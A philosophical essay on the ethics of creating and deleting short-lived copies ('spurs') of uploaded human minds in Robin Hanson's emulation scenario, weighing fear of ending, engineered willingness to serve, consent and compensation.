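On the forum LessWrong, Hanson and several critics argued about a future in which emulations love life, though they may be unhappy, and die in enormous numbers. One participant, Stuart, objected to a world full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a great deal of pain. Hanson replied that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death if we define death broadly. He added that individuals need not often feel terror as death approaches, because that depends mostly on their psychology and how they think about death.

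This answers a worry about fear, but Stuart had a wider one. He said he would gladly accept a future without himself or any copy of him if that prevented the scenario. Hanson suggested that, by Stuart's standards, most people in history should never have lived. Stuart answered that he would have preferred better lives to more lives. When another participant asked how the scenario compared with life now, Hanson said that adding trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the existing billions of humans sounded good to him.

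It is hard to tell whether an emulation's life would be worth living. One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought that people show their lives are worth living by choosing to stay alive. A 56-year-old translator was less sure. She had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and she didn't want to die, but she would have asked anyone proposing to create a second person with the same life why they would want to. Another participant knew people who stayed alive only to make the world better. In a separate discussion on the site, a commenter mentioned experiments in which brain stimulation apparently made mice want something painful.

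Selection makes the problem worse. Hanson predicted that competition would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. If he is right, love of life, like calm about ending, will be common among uploads whether or not it is justified.

If we trust the spurs' love of life, their deletion becomes harder to defend. On the deprivation account, a spur loses more by being deleted the more it would have enjoyed living on. Hanson can say both that spurs love their lives and that they lose almost nothing by ending, but only if the original's future counts as theirs.

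Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes another of Hanson's arguments. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program may be an enormous loss, while erasing one of many copies is a very small one. He writes that we could usually see the deletion of a copy made a few hours earlier as "a rather small loss" too. The reviewer responds, "Really?" Hanson's comparison fairly measures what an employer loses, since the skills survive in other copies, but it doesn't measure what the deleted copy loses. If one of two identical twins dies, the loss to that twin is no smaller because the other can do the same job.

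### Minds made to serve willingly

Perhaps what matters is what the spur wants. If it prefers to end at ten, ending then satisfies that preference. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explores this possibility. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group, owners might select minds that like servitude, while making copies and then switching them off is in a sense killing people.

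Human preferences can adapt to bad treatment. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The widows had probably learned to expect little. Their answers were sincere but a bad guide to how they were doing.

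The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it is permissible to create artificial people who want above all else to serve us. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes such people to order. He argues that nobody chooses their own deepest desires, since ours come from genes and upbringing, and that a person whose strongest desire is to do laundry can have a fulfilling life doing it. Using the machine also doesn't replace any earlier desires, because the person didn't exist before it made them.

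Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) object with the example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers give it a passionate desire to dive into the sun for science. The probe knows they gave it this desire, approves, and feels ecstasy as it dissolves and transmits its last findings. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if the mission were trivial enough, a probe that gladly died for it would lack self-respect, and its designers would have been wrong to create it that way. They also think designers should leave such a being free to examine and change its values.

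A spur that ends for the sake of half a routine report seems much closer to the trivial mission than to a great discovery. Defenders of the forgetting view can reply that a patient who accepts an hour of amnesia for a minor operation does not lack self-respect, but this helps only if the ending really is like amnesia. A spur that lasts an hour would also struggle to meet the demand for time to reflect, though its original may have spent decades examining the values they share.

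Bradley and Saad doubt that Petersen's defence applies to Emma, even if he is right about the machine. Her developer cannot give her the desired values from the start, so it has to instil them through a long process that includes manipulation and fear. An employer editing a spur faces a similar difficulty, because an emulation begins with a human's wish to live, and the employer has to weaken or outweigh that wish to make the spur content to end.

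Any attempt to justify this by consent faces further problems. Emma cannot agree in advance to the process that produces her agreement, because she is not yet able to agree to anything. She cannot be well informed if her developer has to deceive her, and her consent may lapse as her mind changes. We should also demand stronger evidence of consent when the person agreeing is not the one who benefits. Doctors, for example, check consent more carefully when someone offers a kidney to a stranger than when someone needs a routine operation.

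The volunteers in Hanson's scenario have one advantage over Emma. They can understand the plan and agree to lose their fear, without being deceived, before anyone scans or edits them. If they also approve of the change afterwards, both their old and new values support it. This is much stronger consent than a preference an employer secretly installed. But the kidney comparison still applies, because the spur gives up its future while the original and the employer gain.

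Compensation would not remove the objection either. An employer could give each spur an excellent last evening, like the dinner Karnofsky's copy was offered. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of defence hedonic offsetting, and points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Bradley and Saad add that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another. If the spur is a separate person, giving the original a month's holiday does not compensate the spur.

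### Would a spur be better off keeping its fear?

If a billion spurs a day each spent their last five minutes in terror, the total would be about 9,500 years of terror every day. That is a strong reason to remove the fear, whether or not ending is a death. But fear also gives a spur a reason to object, and an objection can save it if the employer has to heed it.

| Spur | If ending is harmless | If ending is a serious loss |
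|---|---|---|
| Calm | Loses nothing | Loses its future without distress, and probably without objecting |
| Frightened, cannot refuse | Suffers for no reason | Suffers, then loses its future |
| Frightened, can refuse | Suffers, and may insist on a costly alternative that it doesn't need | Suffers, but may save itself |

A spur that cannot refuse its ending is worse off frightened than calm, whether or not the ending harms it. Removing its fear is a kindness, as giving morphine to a wounded soldier is, even when nobody can treat the wound. But the employer should not then cite the spur's calm as evidence that the ending does no harm.

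For a spur that can refuse to end, whether fear is worth having depends on whether ending is a serious loss. If it is, five minutes of fear could be worth enduring for many more years of life, and a spur without the fear might give up those years for the sake of a half-finished report. A strong love of life could protect the spur less painfully, since people can turn down a bad bargain without being terrified of it. But an employer that wanted spurs to end quietly would have as much reason to weaken that love as to remove the fear.

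Other spurs also have a stake in whether the fear is kept. If endings are harmful, a society that depends on spurs has few ways to find out, and one is to hear spurs object. An employer that removed the fear from every template would prevent those objections before anyone knew whether they were right. It could instead leave some templates unedited, let their spurs refuse without penalty to their originals, and publish what they said.
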